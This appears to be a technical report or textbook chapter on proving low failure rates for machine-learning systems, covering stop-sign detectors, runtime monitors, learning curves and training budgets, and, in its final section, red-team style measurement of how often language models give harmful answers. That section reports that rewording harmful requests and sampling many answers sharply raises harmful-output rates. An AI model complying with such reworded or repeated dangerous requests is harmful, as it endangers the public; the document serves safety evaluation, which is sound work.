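Tests of separate channels can still support a modest claim without any assumption about dependence. In 2020, Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo published a method for bounding a system's failure rate from failure-free tests of its components. The method takes the worst case among all combinations of component failure rates that would produce no failures at least 5% of the time. Two redundant channels can't fail together more often than the better one fails alone. If each passes n separate tests, the worst case is that each fails at a rate of about 1.5/n, which is also the bound for the pair.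 To show a rate of 1 in a billion, each channel needs about 1.5 billion tests, so the total is still about 3 billion.

The method is more helpful for a chain of components that fails if any component fails. If each component passes n tests on inputs like those it receives in use, the bound for the whole chain is about 3/n, however many components it has. The team can then test the components separately and make a claim no weaker than a test of the complete system would allow.

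Another approach pairs a complex channel with one simple enough that it might have no faults. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed that the probability of both failing on a demand is at most the complex channel's failure rate times the probability that the simple one has any fault. This holds even if the channels don't fail independently, because the simple channel's design either has a fault or doesn't, whichever demand comes next. To get the probability of both failing down to 1 in a billion, a complex channel with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would need a partner with at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a fault. The team could test the complex channel on about 30,000 demands, but they would have to estimate the simple channel's chance of a fault by judging the quality of a proof.

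### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks the model during use and alerts the rest of the system when an output may be wrong. A car, for example, can then slow down, hand over to the driver or use a simpler program. The monitor can also switch the model off outside the conditions the safety claim covers, so the claim doesn't have to hold there.

In their stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues suppose that the detector misses about 200 signs in 100,000 images and that a monitor flags 85 of these misses. At 99.99% confidence, the monitor then catches at least 30% of misses, which raises the miss rate allowed in the detector's test from 0.15% to 0.21%.

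The team could get a slightly better bound by counting unflagged misses directly. The 115 unflagged misses in 100,000 images give an upper bound of 0.16% at 99.99% confidence. Multiplying separate bounds for the detector and the monitor gives about 0.18%, and the chance that at least one of those two bounds is wrong is higher than the chance that the single bound is wrong.

For a very strict claim, proving that the monitor works takes as much data as testing the system without one. Suppose the detector misses 1 sign in 100,000, and the manufacturer wants at most 1 unflagged miss in a billion signs. The monitor may then overlook at most 1 miss in 10,000. To show this at 95% confidence, the team needs about 30,000 misses, all of them flagged. The detector would have to process about 3 billion signs to produce that many.

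A team could collect misses more easily by altering images, using a simulator or running a weaker detector. But the monitor might easily flag misses caused by artificial snow and still fail to flag a faded sign that the detector classifies with high confidence as an advertisement. The team would have to argue that misses produced in these ways are at least as hard to flag as those on the road, and the detector's real misses are too rare to check this well.

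Monitors that recognise unfamiliar conditions are even harder to assess. Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to quantify how well advanced ones perform, because nobody can draw a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions. They recommend such monitors as a last line of defence but would leave them out of the calculation.

Simple checks can be an exception. In their example, half of the out-of-scope uses happen because the car has left Germany, and they assume that satellite positioning detects 99% of these. This removes 49.5% of the out-of-scope risk and raises the permitted miss rate in the detector's test to 0.25%. The location check doesn't detect other out-of-scope uses, such as a stop sign with a new design.

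Monitors also reduce availability through false alarms. If a car passes ten stop signs a day and the monitor raises a false alarm at 1 in 100 of them, the car will slow down or call on its driver unnecessarily about once every ten days. A more sensitive monitor would catch more misses but raise more false alarms.

### Stating how uncertain the evidence is

Subjective logic is a way of calculating with evidence while keeping doubt separate from disbelief. An opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and a base rate, usually ½, that determines how to treat the uncertain part. With r successes and s failures, the usual formulas are

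b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) apply this to a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before use, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so b is 0.956, d is 0.043 and u is 0.001. They then increase u by hand to allow for doubts about the dataset's quality.

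In a driving simulator, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues update the opinion after every ten images. An image counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. With ordinary counting, two violations in ten images would lower a belief of 0.9558 only to 0.9551, so they add a penalty that immediately moves some belief to disbelief. In their simulations, belief dropped after violations and then slowly recovered.

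The penalty makes the method more useful as an alarm than as evidence for a failure rate. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues state that the rule deliberately departs from Bayesian updating, so the result isn't the probability that the detector meets a target, and it has no confidence level in the repeated-testing sense. They also assume that successive groups of ten images are independent, which is doubtful when a car is approaching the same row of cones. The simulator provides the position of every cone, but a real car would need some other way to identify what its detector had missed.

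Stating uncertainty does not reduce the amount of data needed. With a base rate of ½, the expected failure rate is d + u/2. After a million demands without a failure, it is about 1 in a million, and reaching 1 in a billion takes a billion demands without a failure. Any doubt about the data raises the expected rate. If an engineer allows an uncertainty of just 0.001 for wrong labels and unrepresentative images, the expected failure rate is at least 1 in 2,000, however many tests the model passes.

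## How many training examples a model needs to reach its target

A manufacturer can calculate the size of a test from its safety claim, but it has to find the size of the training set largely by experiment. Learning theory has formulas for the number of training examples that guarantees a low error rate, but for the neural networks that find stop signs in images, that number is far more than anyone could label. Teams therefore train on small sets first, measure how the error falls as the sets grow, and extrapolate.

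### Guarantees from learning theory

The simplest guarantee applies when training picks one model from a finite set that the team fixed before seeing any data. If the chosen model makes no errors on n random training examples, its true error rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

n ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε

- M is the number of models in the set.
- ε is the highest error rate that the guarantee allows.
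- δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, so 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence.

The proof is the same as for the simple bound on conditions missing from a random sample, with M models in place of M conditions. The chance that a given model with an error rate above ε gets all n examples right is at most e^(−εn).

A very simple detector with 20 on/off settings has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, versions, so ln M is 13.86. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, n is (13.86 + 3.00) / 0.001, or about 16,900 images. With only one version, ln M is zero and n is about 3,000, the same as in the clean stop-sign test. The other 13,900 images compensate for searching through a million versions, much like a Bonferroni correction.

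When no version is perfect, as is often the case, the guarantee limits the gap between the error rate on the training examples and the true error rate, and n grows with 1/ε², as in Hoeffding's inequality. To keep the gap below 1 in 1,000, the detector with 20 settings needs about 8.8 million images.

Most models have settings that can take any value, so M is infinite. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this by replacing the number of models with what is now known as the VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of examples for which the models can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model sees two measurements of each object, such as redness and roundness, and separates signs from other objects with a straight line on a chart. A line can split three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways, but no four points in all 16, so d is 3. In one common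 version of the bound, a model that makes no errors on n training examples has a true error rate of at most

(2/n) × (d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where e is about 2.718. For the straight line, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes about 117,000 examples. The proof is generous at several steps, so the line would probably need far fewer.

### Why the bounds fail for large networks

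The image classifier ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters. If a computer stores each one in 32 bits, the number of possible networks, M, is 2 to the power of 800 million, and ln M is about 555 million. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000 would take about 555 billion images. With the 1.3 million images that its developers used, the formula gives an upper limit of 42,700% on the error rate. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%.

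The VC bound gives no better estimate of how many training examples a model needs. According to the MLEAP Consortium, the VC dimension of an ordinary layered network is at most roughly its number of layers times its number of parameters. For ResNet-50, this upper limit is about 1.25 billion, a thousand times the number of training images.

Both bounds cover every network that training could produce, including one that has memorised its examples. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image networks can memorise random labels for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The same networks do well on new images when trained on correct labels, so a useful bound has to take account of the data and of the network that training found.

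PAC-Bayesian bounds do this by comparing two probability distributions over the network's parameters. The team chooses the first before training, and the second describes the result of training. The bound is tight if the second fits the data well and is close to the first. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach on a network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. They guaranteed an error rate of at most about 16%, while the measured rate was about 3%. This was an advance for a network with many more parameters than examples, but 16% is 160 times the rate in the stop-sign claim. Other researchers compress a trained network into a smaller one that behaves almost identically, then derive a bound for the smaller one.

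The MLEAP Consortium tried nine bounds on six networks that sorted small pictures of clothing into ten classes. The networks had between 0.6 million and 22 million parameters and trained on 60,000 pictures. The consortium measured the networks' errors as cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a network assigns to the right class. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3.

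The bounds on the gap between training loss and true loss ranged from 1.8 to about 62,000 when calculated before training, and from 1.2 to 147 when calculated after it. The measured gap was at most 0.4. The bounds were also a poor guide to choosing a network. Most of those calculated before training pointed to networks with few parameters, but among the fully connected networks, tuning on separate data selected one with 11 layers over the smallest.

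The consortium then shrank a network to about 425,000 parameters to get a better guarantee. Two bounds fell below 1. The better documented one guaranteed a true loss of at most about 1, which corresponds to a typical probability of only 37% for the right class. Accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures fell from 91% to 89%. The test measured accuracy to within about 0.6 percentage points, which is far more informative than the bound.

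The consortium concluded that some bounds can be precise enough to add confidence in test results for moderately sized networks in aviation. It found the bounds inconclusive for deep networks and relied on a combination of other evidence. A stop-sign team loses little by leaving the bounds out of its safety claim, because a separate test checks one finished network and doesn't have to allow for all the networks that training might have produced.

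### The learning curve

Practical estimates start from a learning curve, which plots a model's error against the number of its training examples. Researchers often fit the formula

error = a × n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of training examples and a sets the overall scale. The exponent b determines how quickly the error falls, and c is the error that remains however large the training set becomes. This remaining error may come from signs too blurred to read, wrong labels, or a model too simple for the task.

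The exponent has a huge effect on cost. With c = 0, the training set has to grow by these factors:

| Exponent b | To halve the error | To cut it tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 2,150 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 10 billion |

If c is above the target, no number of examples is enough. Uncertainty about b also matters. If b is 0.45 instead of 0.5, a tenfold cut takes 167 times the data instead of 100 times.

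To draw the learning curve, a team trains models on growing subsets of its existing examples and tests each model on the same separate test set. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026) does this for networks that classify signals from motion sensors. The researchers used ten training-set sizes, drew several random subsets at each size, trained a new network on each subset and averaged the results before fitting a curve. They also looked for the smallest pilot study that gave a reliable curve, judging reliability by tolerances they had fixed before collecting data. The tenth size was the whole training pool, so they could not treat its result as an independent check.

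The floor is hard to detect. Suppose a stop-sign detector misses 4% of signs after training on 10,000 images, 2% after 40,000 and 1% after 160,000. The curve 4/√n, which has no floor, fits these results exactly. A curve with a floor of 0.2%, a = 6.7 and b = 0.56 fits almost as well.

| Training images | Miss rate with no floor | Miss rate with a floor of 0.2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 4.00% | 4.00% |
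| 40,000 | 2.00% | 1.94% |
| 160,000 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 million | 0.40% | 0.49% |
| 16 million | 0.10% | 0.26% |

The detector reaches 1 miss in 1,000 after 16 million training images on the first curve, but never reaches it on the second. The pilot can't show which curve is right, because a rate of 2% measured on 10,000 test images has a margin of error of about 0.27 percentage points, several times the difference between the curves. The curves are further apart at a million training images, and about 50,000 test images would probably be enough to distinguish them there.

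A forecast should therefore come with a range. The team can repeat the training with different subsets, refit the curve each time and report how much the forecasts vary. It should also try several formulas for the curve, because refitting one formula will miss the error from choosing the wrong one. The team can check its method by leaving out the largest training set, forecasting its result from the smaller ones and comparing the forecast with the actual result.

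Medical researchers have had mixed success with extrapolation. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), a review of the field, reports that such forecasts vary in accuracy and were better when researchers added similar outside data to a small pilot. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) fitted curves of this kind to the AUC of chest X-ray classifiers and found that the slope at about 50 labelled examples correlated strongly with the final AUC. That could help a hospital see early which diseases will be hard to recognise. But forecasts can correlate perfectly with the results and still all be too high, and the AUC doesn't measure how many sick people a model misses at the threshold in use.

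### How far off a forecast can be

A wrong forecast of how many examples a model needs can waste months of labelling work. Outlining every car in 100,000 images takes between 170 and 460 days of continuous work if each image contains ten cars. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022) tested how well a team could predict the amount of data it would need for image classification, object detection and segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. Their data included two driving datasets, nuScenes and BDD100K.

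They treated a small part of each collection, usually 10%, as all the data they had, and trained on up to ten subsets of that part. Then they fitted four formulas to the results and compared the forecasts with results from larger parts of the collection. The table gives the typical error of the accuracy forecasts for ImageNet, in percentage points.

| Share of ImageNet used for the fit | Power law | Arctangent | Logarithm | Algebraic root |
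| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 23.9 | 3.2 | 17.2 | 60.1 |
| 20% | 10.1 | 2.4 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

A formula that predicts accuracy well can still badly misjudge how many images are needed. To reach 67% accuracy, the classifier needed about 900,000 images. Formulas fitted to 600,000 images were off by only 1 to 6 points at that size, but their estimates of the number of images were wrong by 120,000 to 310,000. The curve is so flat there that a small error in accuracy becomes a large error in the number of images. The arctangent had the lowest error in the table, yet with 10% of the data it would have led a team to collect 4.5 million images, five times the number needed.

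Most of the other formulas underestimated how many examples the model needed. In a simulation using the power law, a team that bought all its ImageNet images in one round could end up with only 43% of the images it needed. If the team refitted the curve after each purchase, the worst case rose to 77% with three rounds and 85% with five.

To close the remaining gap, Lucas and colleagues aimed slightly above the real target. They chose the smallest increase that would always have been enough on CIFAR-10 and applied it to the other datasets. With five rounds and this correction, the three formulas that tended to underestimate led to collecting between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum amount of data. With only one round, the correction could overshoot badly. For one nuScenes task, it raised the estimate from 58% of the required data to more than 20 times the required amount.

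A team with only one round of data collection left can fit many formulas and use the lowest and highest estimates as a range. For object detection on nuScenes, the range estimated from 10% of the data contained the true requirement 88% of the time. But it ran from about half the requirement to 31 times as much, which is too wide to set a budget.

The evidence also doesn't extend to error rates near a safety target. These simulations extended the data at most tenfold, which only halves the error when b = 0.3. An ImageNet accuracy of 67% means 330 errors in 1,000, while the stop-sign claim allows one. Lucas and colleagues assumed that the model and the way of collecting images stayed the same, and they estimated results for intermediate dataset sizes by interpolation instead of training a new model at each size.

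### How the type of model changes the curve

Some models have learning curves that no simple formula fits. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, trained 28 methods on up to 265 tabular datasets, in which each example is a row of numbers or categories. They increased the training set by about 9% at a time and repeated each measurement 25 times. In about 14% of the curves for the 72 most carefully chosen datasets, the error rose at some point as data increased, or improvement sped up where it should have slowed down. Up to 5 of these 14 percentage points could be false alarms from the statistical tests.

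| Method | Share of curves that misbehaved |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) | 1.9% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Neural network | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |

Linear discriminant analysis, an older method that separates classes with straight boundaries, did worst when the number of training examples was about equal to the number of input columns. A team with 500 columns might see the error rise between 300 and 500 examples and conclude that more data wouldn't help, just before the error started to fall again. Some neural networks improved suddenly after a long flat stretch, so a flat learning curve in a pilot doesn't prove that the error has reached its minimum either.

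The typical squared error of a power-law fit was more than ten times as large for curves that rose somewhere as for curves that only fell. Putting all input columns on a standard scale largely fixed the problems for neural networks but did little for most other methods. Yan and colleagues used default settings throughout, so careful tuning might remove more of the problems.

A method can have a smooth learning curve and still need a lot of data. Random forests had well-behaved curves here, but van der Ploeg and colleagues found that they needed several times as many events per variable as logistic regression to become stable. A linear model's error often falls quickly and then levels off at a high value, while a more flexible model starts worse and ends better. Yan and colleagues found that when curves cross like this, a search that discards the weakest methods on small samples picks the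 best one less often. A team should therefore keep more than one type of model in its pilot until their ranking stops changing.

### Images, speech, text and pretraining

The type of data affects the exponent. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured learning curves for several tasks. The last column is calculated from their exponents, using the formula with no floor.

| Task | Exponent b | Growth in data needed to halve the error |
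| --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | 0.31 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.30 | 10 times |
| Machine translation | 0.13 | about 200 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.06 to 0.09 | 2,000 to 100,000 times |

The error measures differ between tasks, so the rows are only roughly comparable. For next-word prediction, the error is a loss rather than a share of wrong answers, and a small drop in loss can greatly change what a model can do.

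Pretraining a model on other data reduces the number of labels it needs for a new task. In 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder pretrained a language model on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a specific task. With 100 labelled film reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it could also learn from 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on 50 times as many labelled reviews.

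The advantage of pretraining shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows. In 2018, Kaiming He and colleagues compared object detectors pretrained on ImageNet with detectors trained from scratch. With 1,000 labelled training images, the pretrained detector scored almost three times as high, but with 10,000 the two scored about the same. A pretrained network can therefore have much lower error with few labels and the same error with many, so a forecast from the first few points of its learning curve may be too optimistic.

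Random label errors increase the number of training examples a model needs, but they need not stop it from learning. In 1988, Dana Angluin and Philip Laird analysed yes-or-no labels that are wrong at random with probability η. The number of examples in their bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 1.6 when 10% of labels are wrong, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. Errors with a pattern are worse, because the detector can learn the pattern, and more images from the same labellers will not correct it.

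Artificial variations of existing images are no substitute for new ones either. The MLEAP Consortium added slightly rotated and shifted copies to its 60,000 clothing pictures. The test loss fell until the set reached 100,000 pictures, then rose as the consortium added more copies. The consortium attributes the rise to the training set no longer resembling the unaltered test pictures.

### Whether more data reduces rare and severe failures

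Average error can fall steadily while a model keeps failing in rare situations. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) offers a simple explanation for the shape of the learning curve. It assumes that a model must learn many separate skills and masters each one the first time a training example shows it. If all K skills are equally common, the share still missing after n examples is e^(−n/K), which soon becomes tiny. If a few skills are common and most are rare, the curve is a power law. When the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−(1+β)), the exponent b is β/(1+β), so β = 1 gives b = 0.5.

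In this model, the skills still missing are nearly always the rarest ones. A situation that makes up 1 in 10,000 images has a 37% chance of being absent from 10,000 random images. If the network needs 100 examples to learn it, the team has to collect about a million images. Until then, the failure rate in that situation may stay close to 100%, even as the average failure rate falls with every batch. Real networks transfer some of what they learn between situations, so this model is pessimistic.

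Improving a model in a rare situation takes far fewer images if they are collected from that situation rather than at random. Suppose a detector's miss rate is 4/√n, where n is the number of training images from ordinary conditions, and the same formula applies separately to snow, which affects 1 sign in 1,000. After training on a million random images, 1,000 of them snowy, the detector misses 0.4% of ordinary signs and 12.6% of snowy ones. Another 9,000 random images would barely change either rate, but 9,000 snowy images would lower the snowy miss rate to 4%. They would also reduce the overall miss rate about five times as much as the random images would. To lower the snowy miss rate to 4% with random images alone, the team would need 9 million more.

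Experiments with unevenly sized classes show the same gap. In 2020, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained classifiers on a version of ImageNet in which some classes had over a thousand images and others as few as five. A standard network recognised 66% of test images from classes with more than 100 training images, but only 8% from classes with fewer than 20. Retraining its last layer with all classes equally represented raised accuracy on the rare classes to 27% and lowered accuracy on the common ones to 62%. The training images were the same in both cases, so the number of images was not the only limit on accuracy for rare classes.

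More training data can lower a model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst. In 2023, Rhys Compton and colleagues trained chest X-ray classifiers on data from one hospital or from two. In 43% of the combinations they tried, adding the second hospital's data lowered accuracy for the group of patients on which the classifier did worst. Disease rates differed between hospitals, so a classifier could learn to recognise the hospital and use it to predict the disease.

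In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models on images that differed from the training data in natural ways, such as photographs from new sources. Larger and more varied training sets helped in several cases, but large drops in accuracy remained. Models that stayed accurate under artificial blur or noise often did no better than other models on the natural changes, so a team that trains a detector on simulated fog still has to test it in real fog.

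Researchers have measured how the average performance of driving models grows with data, but they have published much less about dangerous failures. Waymo reported in 2025 that models trained on 500,000 hours of driving improved along a power law as training compute increased, and that they also drove better in simulation. Yupeng Zheng and colleagues studied 4 million recorded driving examples in 2024 and found that average performance followed a power law, and that fairly small amounts of extra data on rare scenarios produced large gains in those scenarios. Neither result gives a rate of missed signs or serious crashes, and applying the exponent for average error to those rates would be a guess.

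Measuring such a curve directly takes a lot of test data. To tell whether extra training has halved a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a team needs roughly 470,000 independent test demands, and rarer failures need proportionally more. The average may improve for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as earlier detection of distant signs. The team should therefore plot the failures that its safety analysis counts, even if that curve is noisier.

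### Setting and revising a training budget

A team can set its budget in rounds:

1. Choose a development goal stricter than the safety claim, such as 1 miss in 2,000 for the claim of 1 in 1,000, so that the detector has a good chance of passing the final test.
2. Check that the labels can support the goal. *How Much Data are Enough?* (2024), a study of outlining structures in brain scans, uses a sample of annotated scans to set realistic expectations before development. If two careful labellers disagree about 1 sign in 100, the team has to resolve that before it can measure 1 miss in 2,000.
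3. Set aside internal test images from separate drives, with extra images of rare and dangerous conditions.
4. Train at five or more sizes, each about twice the last, and repeat each size with several random subsets. Include a pretrained network and at least one other type of model.
5. Fit several formulas, with and without a floor. Check them against the largest training set and record the whole range of forecasts. Draw separate curves for the conditions that matter most.
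6. Buy only the next round of labels. The results of Lucas and colleagues suggest planning for up to five rounds, with more images of the conditions whose curves are furthest from the goal.
7. Compare the new result with the forecast and refit. If the error has stopped falling, examine the failures for wrong labels, missing conditions and signs too small for the camera before buying more images.

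The curve 4/√n reaches 1 miss in 2,000 only after 64 million images. At €0.78 per image, the price that Gottschalk and colleagues assumed, the labels would cost about €50 million. A team with that forecast should first try to improve the curve with a better camera, a different pretrained network or images chosen from the conditions where the detector fails. It could also narrow the conditions its claim covers or add a second sensor, which may prevent more accidents for the same money.

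Once the detector meets the goal on the internal tests, the team stops training and runs the final test on images that nobody has used before. If the detector fails, the team can add those images to the training set but then needs a new test set for the next attempt.

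## Rare failures of language models and AI agents

Unlike a stop-sign detector, a language model can give different answers to the same input. It normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the likely ones, so it may refuse a dangerous request a thousand times and then comply. Developers can remove this randomness by always taking the most likely token (greedy decoding), but chat services usually don't.

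Very low failure rates matter more for language models because people send them billions of prompts a day. At a billion prompts a day, a model that fails once in a million prompts fails 1,000 times. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that takes about 3 million random prompts without a failure. A computer can send that many prompts, but people can't read that many answers, so another model has to grade most of them.

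The operating distribution is also harder to sample. Roads change slowly, but users keep finding new tasks for a language model, and some users look for prompts that make it fail. A random sample of last month's conversations may therefore not represent next month's use. A developer can make a firmer claim about a narrow product, such as an assistant that only answers questions about train tickets.

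### More prompts or more answers

Each prompt has its own failure probability, and the model's failure rate is the average of these probabilities over the prompts it receives. If a tester draws 2,995 of these prompts at random, takes one answer to each and finds no failure, the test supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The calculation is the same as for stop signs and needs no correction for the randomness of the answers.

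Several answers to one prompt are clustered examples, like frames from one drive. Suppose 1 prompt in 100 is risky, and the model fails in 10% of its answers to risky prompts and in none of its other answers. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000. The table shows how often different tests would find no failure.

| Prompts | Answers to each | Total answers | Chance of finding no failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
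| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 5% |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 14% |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 38% |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 37% |

The last test uses 33 times as many answers as the first but is seven times as likely to miss the problem. There is a 37% chance that none of its 100 prompts is risky, and collecting more answers to the same prompts doesn't lower that chance.

With N prompts and M answers to each, the variance of the measured failure rate is

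(V₁ + V₂/M) / N

where V₁ is the variance of the failure probabilities between prompts and V₂ is the average variance among answers to the same prompt. Taking more answers reduces only the second term. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives a formula of this form for comparing models. It shows that one answer per prompt is best for a fixed total number of answers, provided that new prompts cost nothing.

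When prompts are expensive, such as when experts have to write them, it can be worth collecting more than one answer to each. Let C be the cost of a new prompt divided by the cost of one more answer, and let ρ be the correlation between results on the same prompt. Collecting about √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ) answers per prompt gives the most precise estimate for a given budget. In the example above, ρ is about 0.1, so if a prompt costs 100 times as much as an answer, the best number is about 30 answers per prompt.

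Results on ordinary benchmarks also support using more prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Its planning method therefore adds questions first and rewords them only when no new ones are left. With agents that search for documents, a tester can also repeat the search or have the model read the same documents again. In *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), a budget of about 34 million tokens covered 446 questions with two searches each and one reading per search, but only 174 questions with five readings per search.

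Prompts with the same meaning can have very different failure probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways. For one request, about spreading hostility to foreigners, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, would give a harmful answer about once in 8 million tries. For the worst rewording of that request, the estimate was 28%. A million answers to the original wording would probably have included no harmful ones.

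Testing needs repeated answers to each request if the safety claim covers users who keep asking the same question. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share of requests that produced a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

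### When a model does the grading

The grader in that experiment was also a language model, and even rare grading errors add up over 10,000 answers. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to produce a harmful answer even if none did. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were much rarer. If they were equally common for every model and request, they could affect at most 1 answer in 50,000, which would explain no more than 18% of the requests. But the grader may wrongly flag one model's refusals more often than another's, so people would have to check the flagged answers to find out how many were harmful.

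A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct the measured failure rate. Let s be the share of real failures that the grader flags and f the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the grader flags a share sp + f(1 − p) of all answers. Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to accuracy and estimates s and f from a calibration set of answers that people have labelled.

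The correction works badly for rare failures. Suppose the model fails once in 1,000 answers, and the grader catches 90% of failures but flags 1% of acceptable answers. The grader then flags about 11 answers in 1,000, ten of them wrongly. With the exact error rates, the formula recovers the true rate of 1 in 1,000. But if people find ten false alarms among 1,000 acceptable answers, the false-alarm rate f could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected failure rate then ranges from below zero to about 7 in 1,000. To measure f to within 1 in 10,000, people would need to label about 3.8 million acceptable answers.

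Having people recheck every flagged answer takes much less work. In a test of 100,000 answers, they would read about 1,090 and discard the false alarms. The only grading errors left would be the failures that the grader missed.

A larger test can allow for failures that the grader misses. If the grader catches at least 90% of failures, a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 produces on average at least 0.9 confirmed failures per 1,000 answers. The team can show that the grader catches at least 90% by giving it 36 known failures and checking that it flags them all. A test of about 4,100 prompts with no confirmed failures then supports the claim that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Each step has at most a 2.5% risk of error, so the overall confidence is at least 95%.

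This works only if the 36 known failures are as easy to recognise as the ones the model will produce in use. A grader may catch every crude example and overlook a polite, well-written answer with one dangerous error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections become unstable when the calibration set is small, and biased when its answers differ from those in the test. The paper's diagnostic checks would not detect this difference. Using one calibration set for several models is also risky, because the grader may be more accurate on some models' answers than on others'.

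### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A developer who can test 1,000 prompts may want to know how the model will behave on 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a forecast based on each tested prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the prompt makes the model fail. Even if the test produced no failures, if the highest elicitation probability rises from 1 in a million among 100 prompts to 1 in 10,000 among 1,000, it will probably rise further among 100,000.

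The forecast has five steps:

1. Draw evaluation prompts at random from the same source as the prompts expected in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each prompt.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share S of evaluation prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
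5. For n prompts in use, set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert this score back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which ln S falls in a straight line at high scores.

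Two points on the line are enough for a rough forecast. Suppose 1 evaluation prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent then falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. At the same rate, it should fall to about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000, so the model should fail about 1.7% of the time on the riskiest of 100,000 prompts.

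A few extreme prompts can greatly change the forecast. If the riskiest of the 1,000 prompts had an elicitation probability of 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 1.7% to 6%. At 3 in 100,000, it would fall to 0.3%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it remains.

The highest elicitation probability isn't the model's failure rate. If the riskiest of 100,000 prompts fails 1.7% of the time, it adds only about 1.7 in 10 million to the average. The method can also forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen limit, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once:

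1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This risk can be high even if no prompt is especially dangerous. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each of a million prompts, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two of Anthropic's Claude models, each before and after safety training. For each model, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They made the forecast by fitting a line to the ten highest scores and, for comparison, also fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

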